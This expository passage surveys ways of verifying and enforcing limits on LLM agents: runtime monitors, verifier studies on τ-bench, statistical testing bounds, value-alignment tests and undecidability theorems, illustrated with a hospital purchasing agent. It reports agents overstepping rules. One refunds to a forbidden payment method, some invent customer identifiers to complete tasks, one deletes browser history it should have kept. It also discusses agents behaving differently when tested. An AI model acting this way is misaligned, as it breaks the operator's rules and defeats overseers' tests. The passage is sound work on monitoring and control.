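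Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, using descriptions of the risks in the test. When OpenAI's o1, an older model, wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. One of o1's rules stopped the robot from pouring any liquid, even onto a houseplant.

Some rules depend on facts that don't appear in the agent's planned action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that refunds purchases only to the original payment method or a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions contained the rule. The paper's system, Agent-C, looks up the original payment method in the shop's database. A solver then checks whether adding the proposed action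 to the run would break any rule. If it would, Agent-C has the language model generate a different action.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. With open-weight models, 38% of the behaviour complied with the rules without a monitor, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C reaches 100% by design, because it lets an action through only if the action satisfies the formulas. This figure does not measure whether the formulas capture what the shop meant.

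A monitor can also estimate whether a violation is coming. ProbGuard, a later system from the AgentSpec team, learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation. According to Dantas and colleagues, it warned of violations in simulated driving up to about 16 seconds ahead without false alarms, and reduced unsafe behaviour in household agents by 65%. Its warnings depend on the record of past runs, so it could miss a new kind of order.

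### Completing the task safely

An agent can satisfy every rule by giving up on its task, so a useful measure is safe success, the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured safe success on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Across 2,970 runs, they compared a plain agent with versions in which the same language model also acted as a verifier, checking each proposed action and asking for a revision if it broke a rule.

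In its best result, with GPT-OSS-20B in the online shop, the verifier intercepted 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
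| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The table shows that blocking unsafe actions didn't lead the agents to find safe ones. It doesn't show that blocking made them worse, because they almost never succeeded safely without the verifier either. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B still completed about 21% of the airline tasks. In the shop, the rate was near zero, but the figure for safety blocks comes from only three runs. Both rates include tasks completed unsafely. The version with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

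Many of the violations involved invented identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account it had never verified. GPT-OSS-20B made up information like this in 94% of its shop runs.

Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that one reason agents recover so badly is that a refusal creates a situation that was rare in training, where the agent is more likely to make another mistake. If the error rate per step is ε, the number of errors over T steps could then grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$, which is up to 20 times as many errors over 20 steps. No study in their review tests this explanation.

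On the same benchmark, Kamath and colleagues found that enforcement with Agent-C increased the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These models are much stronger than those that Sah and colleagues tested, but that probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, also rose from 25.5% to 53.3% in the shop. Agent-C checks formal rules against the database and helps the model find a permitted action, whereas Sah's verifier is a language model that can only object. The two studies also score violations differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

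*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 45 ordinary computer tasks with a hidden complication. For example, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history in a browser that also contains other history the agent should keep. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview acted as a guardrail and judged each action in advance, safe completions stayed at 62.2%, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, and the guardrail ended the remaining 4.4% of runs after repeated objections.

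Unsafe completions fell by two, which is too few to show a reliable effect. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. It had judged 80% of actions correctly in a separate test, but did much worse on actions from these complicated tasks. "Delete all history" looks like progress towards the user's goal, and nobody had written a rule about the other entries. A formal monitor would also have missed the problem unless somebody had thought of that rule.

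Ten of the studies in Dantas and colleagues' review concern enforcement. The review grades certainty on a four-level scale from medicine, in which the lowest grade means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. Two claims about enforcement, one favorable and one unfavorable, get this grade. The first, based on AgentSpec and Agent-C, is that enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains. The second, based only on Sah and colleagues, is that enforcement reduces safe success. Sah and colleagues' own results don't support the second claim, because safe success was no lower with the verifier.

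One person selected the studies for the review, and in a later check three of its authors found eleven relevant studies that it had missed. The evidence is also ageing quickly, since Sah, Kamath and Mohammadmirzaei and their co-authors tested no model newer than 2025. Better models may recover from a refusal more often, but they may also be better at getting around rules.

To block the invented identifiers without relying on better models, Sah and colleagues propose that an ordinary program reject any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier lookup. Of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compare, only Agent-C even partly checks whether credentials are genuine. To protect its approval limit from invented approvals, a hospital could keep the managers' signatures in a log that the agent can't write to and compare every approval number with that log before an order goes out.

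## What tests can guarantee about behaviour and about the objective

Software can check a signature against a log, but no log shows whether a message misleads a manager. To test a limit like that, the hospital can run the agent many times, have people judge the results, and calculate how often the agent might still break it.

### Violation rates after a clean record

Suppose the agent breaks a limit with probability p on each task. It then passes n independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% confidence bound, one finds the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

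$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.03%. This means if the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

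If the agent places 100 orders a day, a rate of 0.03% means about 11 violations a year. For a company whose agents take a million actions a day, it means 300 violations a day. A bound of one in a million requires about three million tests without a violation. If each test takes 20 seconds, 100 copies of the agent could finish them in a week, but a person who spent one minute judging each result would need 50,000 hours. An AI judge would be faster, but if it missed half of the violations, the bound would double.

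A single violation in n tests raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 4.7/n. The developers would probably fix the agent and test again, but repeated testing can also mislead them. Suppose they test 20 versions on fresh cases, and every version has a true violation rate of 0.03%. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions in which the hospital will use the agent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the agent always treats the rewordings alike, the hospital in effect has 100 tests and a bound of 3%. Random tests also cover rare conditions poorly. If one order in a thousand is placed during a drug shortage, 10,000 random tests include only about ten such orders. Even if the agent passes all ten, it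 could still break the limit in a quarter of all shortages. The hospital could add tests for shortages, but it can only add tests for the kinds of emergency it has thought of.

Finally, the agent must behave the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. If an agent can recognise tests, even a billion clean runs may reveal nothing about how it behaves in use. The agent can also change after the tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on language models that another company maintains and may update without notice. If a hospital rents such a model, its test results may no longer apply after an update.

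### Seldonian algorithms

Developers can build the test into the training procedure. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that they named Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour, g, that is above zero when a trained system θ is unacceptable. The user also chooses a tolerance δ. If a(D) is the system that algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

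$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The safety test for language models by Chittepu and colleagues, described in the section on joining an objective to its limits, follows this design. The algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the data and returns it only if an upper bound on g, calculated from the rest, is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". A test on the first part would be biased in the candidate's favour, because the algorithm chose the candidate for doing well on that data.

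One way to calculate the bound is Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent measurements with mean $\bar z$ and range b, the true mean is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\bar z+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This bound holds for any distribution with that range, so it is very cautious. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 tests without a violation, it gives a maximum violation rate of 1.2%, compared with 0.03% from the rule of three. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, says that strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. It recommends "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use approximate bounds such as Student's t-test.

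The t-test is a poor choice for rare violations. If no test case contains a violation, the sample's standard deviation is zero, so the bound is zero however many tests were run. An agent that breaks a limit once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and the t-test would then give a guarantee that it never breaks the limit. For yes-or-no violations, the hospital could instead use the exact calculation behind the rule of three.

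Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting grades in the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to the researchers' website, *AI Safety*. Two quasi-Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05.

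In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The user only had to recognise dangerously low blood sugar in a record, without knowing which doses caused it. A standard algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure mean that its failure rate is below 1.5% with about 95% confidence, at least for simulated patients.

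"No solution found" is acceptable here because the patient can keep the old settings, just as the hospital could keep its current purchasing system. But the guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable system, not what share of the returned systems are unacceptable. Suppose every candidate is unacceptable and δ is 5%. The algorithm may then reject 95 out of 100 candidates and return the other five, so every system it returns is unacceptable. A hospital that keeps retraining until something passes would therefore end up with an unacceptable system.

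To avoid ending with no solution, the quasi-Seldonian method of Chittepu and colleagues trains the model against a stricter limit than the one in the final test. This didn't obviously make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated this method's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address bad behaviour the user never considered, such as leaving the hospital across town without antibiotics.

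### Conformal risk control

A safety test accepts or rejects a finished agent. With conformal risk control, engineers instead adjust a setting until the expected error is low enough. Suppose a classifier rates how likely each message to a supplier is to reveal patient data, and a person reviews every message rated above a cut-off. Let λ be the strictness of this filter.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from n past cases for which people know the right answer. Let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on these cases at setting λ, and B the largest possible loss. They choose the least strict setting for which

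$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. If the hospital has 999 labelled messages, counts each missed leak as a loss of 1 and accepts a risk of 1%, the condition becomes (missed leaks + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01. The filter may then miss at most nine leaks in those messages.

The proof treats the new message as the thousandth case. If engineers knew whether it was a leak, they could choose the setting at which at most 1% of all 1,000 messages leak. Any of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so its chance of leaking would also be at most 1%. The formula counts the new message as a leak, so it always gives a setting at least as strict as that one. A stricter filter never lets more leaks through, so the risk stays within 1%.

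The table shows how many clean tests each method needs before it can support a given limit, with 95% confidence for the first two.

| Method | Below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 300 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 15,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Conformal risk control | 99 | 999 | 999,999 |

Conformal risk control needs the fewest messages because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation is taken over both the past cases and the new one. The hospital, however, calibrates its filter once and then uses it all year. With 999 messages, a 1% limit and no ties in the classifier's scores, the true leak rate would be above 1% in about 46% of calibrations and above 1.6% in about 5%. The other 54% or so would have leak rates below 1%, which keeps the average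 within the limit.

The proof also fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. Suppose the hospital's loss also counts emergency orders delayed by review. A stricter filter then prevents more leaks but delays more orders. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in such cases the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user chose.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such losses and uses it to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old, safe one. Suppose the hospital's staff signed bulk contracts for 2% of orders and the new agent would sign them for 40%. Each old bulk contract then counts 20 times in an estimate of the agent's risk. If one of 20 bulk contracts among 1,000 old orders led to a stock-out, and no other order did, the estimated risk is 20/1,000, or 2%. Such an estimate can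 rest on little evidence, in this case a single contract. The method limits how many times more often the new policy may take an action than the old one did, so that the deployed policy stays within the accepted risk. In tests on medical questions, it controlled the share of false claims more tightly than earlier methods and kept more of the true ones.

*Taming Variability* (2025) lists several other uses with language models, such as deciding when a model should decline to answer or which model should handle a request. A common way to reduce false claims is to split an answer into claims and delete the doubtful ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the remaining text often needs repair, and that a language model may add new false claims when rewriting it. Its method instead shifts the model's choice among complete answers towards more reliable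 ones.

Such methods can't make an inaccurate model accurate without discarding many of its answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, calculates the minimum. If a model is wrong in a share μ of cases and at most a share α of the released answers may be wrong, then it must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the error limit is 10%. Even a filter that removed only wrong answers would have to remove about 15.6 of them, leaving 8.4 wrong answers out of 84.4. Real filters also remove correct answers, so they have to remove more in total.

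Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. When the limit on the error rate was strict (below roughly 20%), the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit. Stronger models would probably do better, since the minimum falls to zero once a model's error rate is below the limit.

A second result may matter more for a hospital. When Kotte calibrated a filter on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate was above the limit, the error rate among the released answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that kept adjusting the filter during use didn't prevent this. A separate monitor correctly certified none of the 16, but it required all the right answers, and a hospital that already had those would have little need for the model.

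### Testing an objective with a few questions

All these methods bound how often something goes wrong in familiar conditions. If a test could establish the agent's objective, people could predict what the agent would do in new conditions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) describe such a test in *Value Alignment Verification* and compare it to a driving test. They call an agent aligned with a person if every policy that is best under the agent's reward is also best under the person's.

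They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. Suppose the two features are thousands of pounds saved and days without a drug. The manager's weights are (1, −20), so she accepts a day without the drug only if it saves more than £20,000. The agent's weights are $(w_1,w_2)$. The agent can place a normal order, with no saving and no days without the drug, or switch to a cheaper supplier and go one day without it. On some days the switch saves £10,000 and on others £30,000. The manager would refuse the first switch (10 − 20 is negative) and accept the second. The agent makes the same choices if

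$$-10w_1-w_2>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 30w_1+w_2>0$$

Together these mean that $w_1$ is positive and that the agent counts a day without the drug as a loss of between £10,000 and £30,000. Two questions are therefore enough to test it. The agent passes if it would not go a day without the drug to save £10,000 but would do so to save £30,000. An agent with weights (1, −15) passes, one with (1, −5) fails the first question, and one with (1, −40) fails the second. Because the inequalities are strict, they also exclude an agent with weights (0, 0), which is indifferent to everything and could do anything.

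In general, each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives another inequality. If Δ is the matrix of feature differences and w′ the agent's weights, the test checks whether every entry of Δw′ is positive. Many inequalities follow from others, so they don't need separate questions. For instance, an agent that passes both questions would also refuse to go without the drug for £5,000. Brown and colleagues found that two questions were enough to verify any rational agent in a small simulated world with a goal, ordinary ground and water.

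The test covers only the choices that went into it. If another supplier offers to save £18,000 in exchange for a day without the drug, the agent with weights (1, −15) accepts, although the manager would refuse. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can approximately verify an agent across an infinite family of environments by using two specially designed ones. But the tester must know the reward exactly, be free to design the two environments, and see the agent's entire policy in each.

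When people can't state their weights, a program can estimate them from their choices. In a driving simulation where a computer stood in for the person, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one of them used only six questions. Accuracy was 72% in a pilot study with real people's preferences.

The assumptions are hard to justify for a language model. An agent may care about a feature that isn't on the list. For example, an agent that also prefers a certain supplier will pass if neither question mentions suppliers, and then overpay that supplier. The agent must also act on the preferences it reports, and many of the models that Li and colleagues tested did not. Brown and colleagues show that watching the agent's actions instead can't establish exact alignment either, because an agent that chose correctly once may choose differently the next time it faces the same situation.

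### When opposite objectives fit the same behaviour

Brown and colleagues also assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it always chooses what is best by its own reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without this assumption, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

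The mathematics applies equally to an AI agent. Suppose an observer knows every order that the hospital's agent would place in every situation. All of these descriptions fit:

| Objective | Planner |
|---|---|
| Low cost | Chooses well, apart from occasional mistakes |
| High cost | The same planner with its goal reversed, so it pursues the opposite of its objective |
| None, since every outcome is worth zero | Places these orders whatever the objective |
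| Placing exactly these orders | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

More observations can't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Choosing the simplest description, as scientists often do, probably wouldn't pick out the first one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The second description is almost as simple as the first, because it needs little more than two added minus signs. The last two are probably simpler than the first, because they require only the policy and a few lines of code, while the first also has to specify which orders were mistakes.

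The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible description is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which these small changes to a program are short. This seems fair, because designing a language around the right answer would only hide the missing assumption.

All four descriptions predict the same orders, so which one is true doesn't matter as long as nothing changes. It would matter if the hospital improved the agent's planning and left its objective alone. An agent whose objective was low cost would make fewer mistakes. An agent whose objective was high cost, but whose faulty planning had led it to keep costs low, would start buying the most expensive medicines. The same problem arises when someone infers a manager's objective from her past decisions and gives it to a more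 capable system.

One reply is that people judge each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data. They cite an early attempt that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. Other researchers treat biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption they reject.

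Besides observing an AI agent's behaviour, its developers know which reward they used in training and can examine the network's internal activations. The theorem doesn't cover either of these sources of evidence. They could make "low cost, with mistakes" far more plausible than "high cost, pursued backwards", but they don't yet prove it. Until they do, a hospital that upgrades its agent can't reuse the old test results on the grounds that the objective is the same, and would have to run the three million tests again.

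## What the general impossibility theorems rule out

The hospital could skip most of those tests if a program could read each new version of the agent and correctly report whether it will ever break a limit. No program can do this for every possible agent. This result builds on Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, and since 2021 researchers have derived similar theorems about AI. Großmann cites some of them in arguing that alignment is not solvable, but the theorems concern every program that anyone could write, and the hospital needs a guarantee for only one.

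### From the halting problem to a leaked record

The halting problem asks whether a given program M, started on a given input w, ever stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker, which could read any agent's code and always tell correctly whether the agent would ever send a patient record to a supplier. The checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write an agent that runs M on w internally and sends nothing in the meantime.
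3. Make the agent's next instruction "send a patient record to the supplier". The agent reaches this instruction only if M stops.
4. Give the agent's code to the checker.

The agent leaks a record exactly when M halts on w, so the checker's result also shows whether M halts on w. Writing the agent requires no understanding of M, so the method works for every program.

Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem in every case. Suppose a program H did. One could then write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D.

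Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction as the four steps above and credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues. Their 2021 paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied it to whether an AI system will harm people. Any harmful action can replace the leaked record, so the argument works for any definition of harm.

Pérez-Acle also describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote in November 2026. A test run of a million steps finds nothing wrong, but certifying the program would require proving the conjecture.

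In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the difficulty extends to almost everything one might ask about a program's behaviour. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program x computes, and let P be a set of such functions, for instance those that never output a patient record. If some program computes a function in P and some other program computes a function outside P, then no algorithm can decide for every program x whether

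$$\varphi_x\in P$$

Rice's theorem applies only if the property being checked concerns what a program does. A rule about the program's text, such as "the code contains no instruction that sends email", can be easy to check. The theorem also assumes that the checking algorithm must handle arbitrary programs, written in a language that can express any computation and run without a limit on time or memory. If the algorithm only has to handle certain kinds of program, the theorem may not apply.

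For some limits, such as a ban on leaks, anyone can confirm a violation by running the agent until it happens, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe agent. Pérez-Acle shows that for other requirements, no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. One such requirement is that the supplier must receive the same messages whatever a patient's diagnosis is. If the agent has sent a message in a run with one diagnosis but not in a run with another, the second run may simply be slower. The same limit on confirmation applies to the requirement that every ward eventually gets an answer.

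### How much the AI versions add

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues assume that people have settled what they want and written it down as a judge, a function that accepts or rejects each output given its input. Even then, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies the judge. They acknowledge that this is essentially a restatement of Rice's theorem, but it shows that agreement about values wouldn't remove the computational problem.

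In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects them. They construct a new version of the system that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that always reaches a decision must therefore be wrong about some proposal. They call this result close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they also show that no search program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains at least one. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

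Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He describes his theorem as Rice's theorem "one level up", applied to the property of preserving safety. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is, so only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

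His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it produces an output for every input, but every modified program produces an output for at most one input. The next version is therefore never safe, and an algorithm that always answers "no" when asked whether it is safe is always right. The theorem's question is hard here only because we may not know whether the current version is safe, but the conclusion is about cases where we do know.

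Other papers address how much computation it takes to verify safety. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem. The reduction is a textbook one, and the result is the counterpart of the NP-completeness result for finding an input on which a network breaks a rule.

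Yao extends the result to small error rates, but only to those below $2^{-m}$, the share of inputs that a single failure represents. The theorem therefore covers a tolerance of one in a billion only up to m = 29, where a computer can try all 537 million inputs. This contradicts the paper's claim that the tolerance falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. For larger m, three billion random inputs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a billion is unsafe, however complex the system is.

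Yao also argues that robustly safe networks have measure zero among all possible weight settings, so training would practically never find one. But the proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights. If it is continuous, any network that exceeds the required margin has a neighbourhood of positive volume in which every network also exceeds it.

Agarwal (2026) argues in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that a verification procedure can have any two of three properties, soundness, generality and tractability, but never all three. A sound procedure certifies only aligned systems, a general one certifies every aligned system over all inputs, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

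The theorem's conditions contradict each other, however. One is that alignment depends only on a system's outputs, and another is that two networks can differ in alignment even if they give the same output for every input. Much of the evidence for the second condition concerns systems that match on their training data but differ on other inputs, like the agents that learned "buy at the lowest cost" and "buy from that supplier", so these systems aren't examples of it.

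Two of the three steps in Agarwal's proof don't need the second condition, so the contradiction doesn't affect them. One combines Rice's theorem with the known hardness of checking networks. The other assumes that a fast procedure can test a system on only finitely many inputs and would therefore miss any difference on the others. That assumption holds for checkers that only submit inputs and look at outputs, but a verifier can also read the network itself. The section on trained networks used a few lines of algebra to prove a bound for infinitely many inputs at once.

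Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let P(x) mean that x, a record of one input and the system's output, complies with a policy. Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory and any large enough n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form

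$$P(x)\;\wedge\;K(x)>n$$

Suppose a theory could prove, for some large n, that no program shorter than n bits prints a particular string x. A short program could then search through all the theory's proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for any string, and print that string. This program needs a fixed number of instructions plus about log n bits to store n. For large n, that is much less than n bits, which contradicts what the theory proved.

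Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. But the argument only shows that nobody can prove that a case x has Kolmogorov complexity K(x) > n, which Gregory Chaitin had established by 1974. Proving that x is compliant can still be easy. Suppose the agent places an order for £9,000 and adds a million random digits as a comment. The order almost certainly has a very high Kolmogorov complexity, but a single comparison proves that it costs less than £10,000.

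### Proving a limit without predicting the agent

The sound theorems all leave engineers free to choose which program to build. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from parts with proven properties, or adding a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a safe default.

The hospital could put such a filter between the agent and its suppliers. The agent can't contact a supplier directly and can only submit a form with a drug code, a quantity, a price and a supplier from an approved list. A small program, the gateway, then applies one rule:

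- If the price is at most £10,000, or the managers' log contains an unused approval for exactly this order, send the form.
- Otherwise, send nothing.

Since this rule applies to every outgoing order, no order above £10,000 goes out without approval. The proof is a few lines long and doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it holds for any connected agent, provided that orders can leave only through the gateway and only managers can write to the log.

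Suppose the agent from the halting argument, which runs M and then tries to send a patient record, is connected to the gateway. If M never stops, the agent sends nothing. If M stops, the gateway rejects the record because it isn't a valid form. The hospital therefore no longer needs to know whether M stops, which nobody can decide in general. The rule still has the same gaps, so the agent could split a large order in two or reveal a diagnosis by ordering a rare drug.

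A filter can enforce any limit whose violations it can recognise just before they happen. If an agent never breaks the limit, the filter never intervenes, so the agent behaves the same with or without it. Every agent that stays within such a limit therefore behaves identically to some provably safe system, even though no checker can recognise all the safe programs.

Pérez-Acle proved that any sound checker must fail to certify some safe program about as long as the checker itself. The program in his proof searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound checker can't certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program never does anything visible. A program that simply does nothing is easy to certify and could replace it without losing anything useful.

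Filters are less useful for rules that require the system to do something. Melo and colleagues point out that a judge can evaluate an output only if the system produces one, and that an agent running in a loop might not. They suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. If the hospital's agent hasn't submitted an order by five o'clock, for example, the gateway could place the standing order with the most reliable supplier. For the rule about diagnoses, the hospital could give the ordering agent only the total demand for each drug. The agent then couldn't reveal a diagnosis unless someone could infer it from the totals, which might be possible for a rare disease.

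### Proofs, unknown answers and time limits

Some agents also write programs that the hospital would want to run, such as one that forecasts demand. The hospital could require a proof with each program, which is called proof-carrying code. A checker only has to verify the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Moser and colleagues discuss the same idea for agents that modify themselves, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. If the proof rules are sound, this requirement never lets a bad change through, but it must also rule out infinitely many good ones.

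A checker can also answer "unknown" and reject whatever it doesn't understand. The Linux kernel has a verifier for small extension programs that works like this, admitting only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes what such a checker has to achieve. Let P now be the set of all safe programs, O the ones the checker must accept, and A the ones it does accept. Then the requirement is

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P$$

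If O contains every safe program, A has to equal P, and Rice's theorem applies. But the hospital might need only programs that make one pass through a table of past orders and print a forecast. A checker can recognise these from their text, so it can accept all of them and still reject every unsafe program.

Another option is to ask only about a fixed number of steps. Nayebi, who designed the five utilities for a corrigible assistant, proves by another reduction from the halting problem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has altered will ever break the corrigibility rules. But he shows that the question is decidable for a fixed, finite horizon, and that a fast randomised algorithm can certify safety over that horizon.

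If a program is limited to T steps, a checker can always run it for T steps and see what happens, but getting the answer faster is hard. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes with enough steps left for the program to act on the prediction, the prediction is wrong, so a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on this program. In the worst case, it can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can't do damage.

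The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either. A program with m bits of memory that runs longer than $2^m$ steps must repeat an earlier state, so in principle a checker could stop there. But as in model checking, the number of states quickly becomes too large to check.

Time limits can also hide a slow decline. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each improve the test score while the system gets worse. Suppose the hospital tests its agent on ten kinds of request, each with a one-minute limit. The original agent answers all ten correctly but takes two minutes on each, so it scores zero. Each update makes the agent fast on one kind of request and useless on another. After five updates the score has risen from zero to five, but the agent can now handle only five kinds of request. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

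To measure how often an ordinary program would defeat a simple check, Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. The difficult cases seem to be mainly programs written to defeat the checker. This is weak evidence about AI agents, which are vastly larger and don't consist of random instructions.

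### Do general-purpose agents fit these designs?

Großmann replies that solving narrow problems under restricted conditions doesn't establish general guarantees. Yao adds that average cases offer little reassurance when a system is good at optimising, because it will search for the rare situations in which breaking a rule helps it achieve its objective. A hospital agent that can write code, negotiate by email and improve its own software is very different from a program that prints a forecast.

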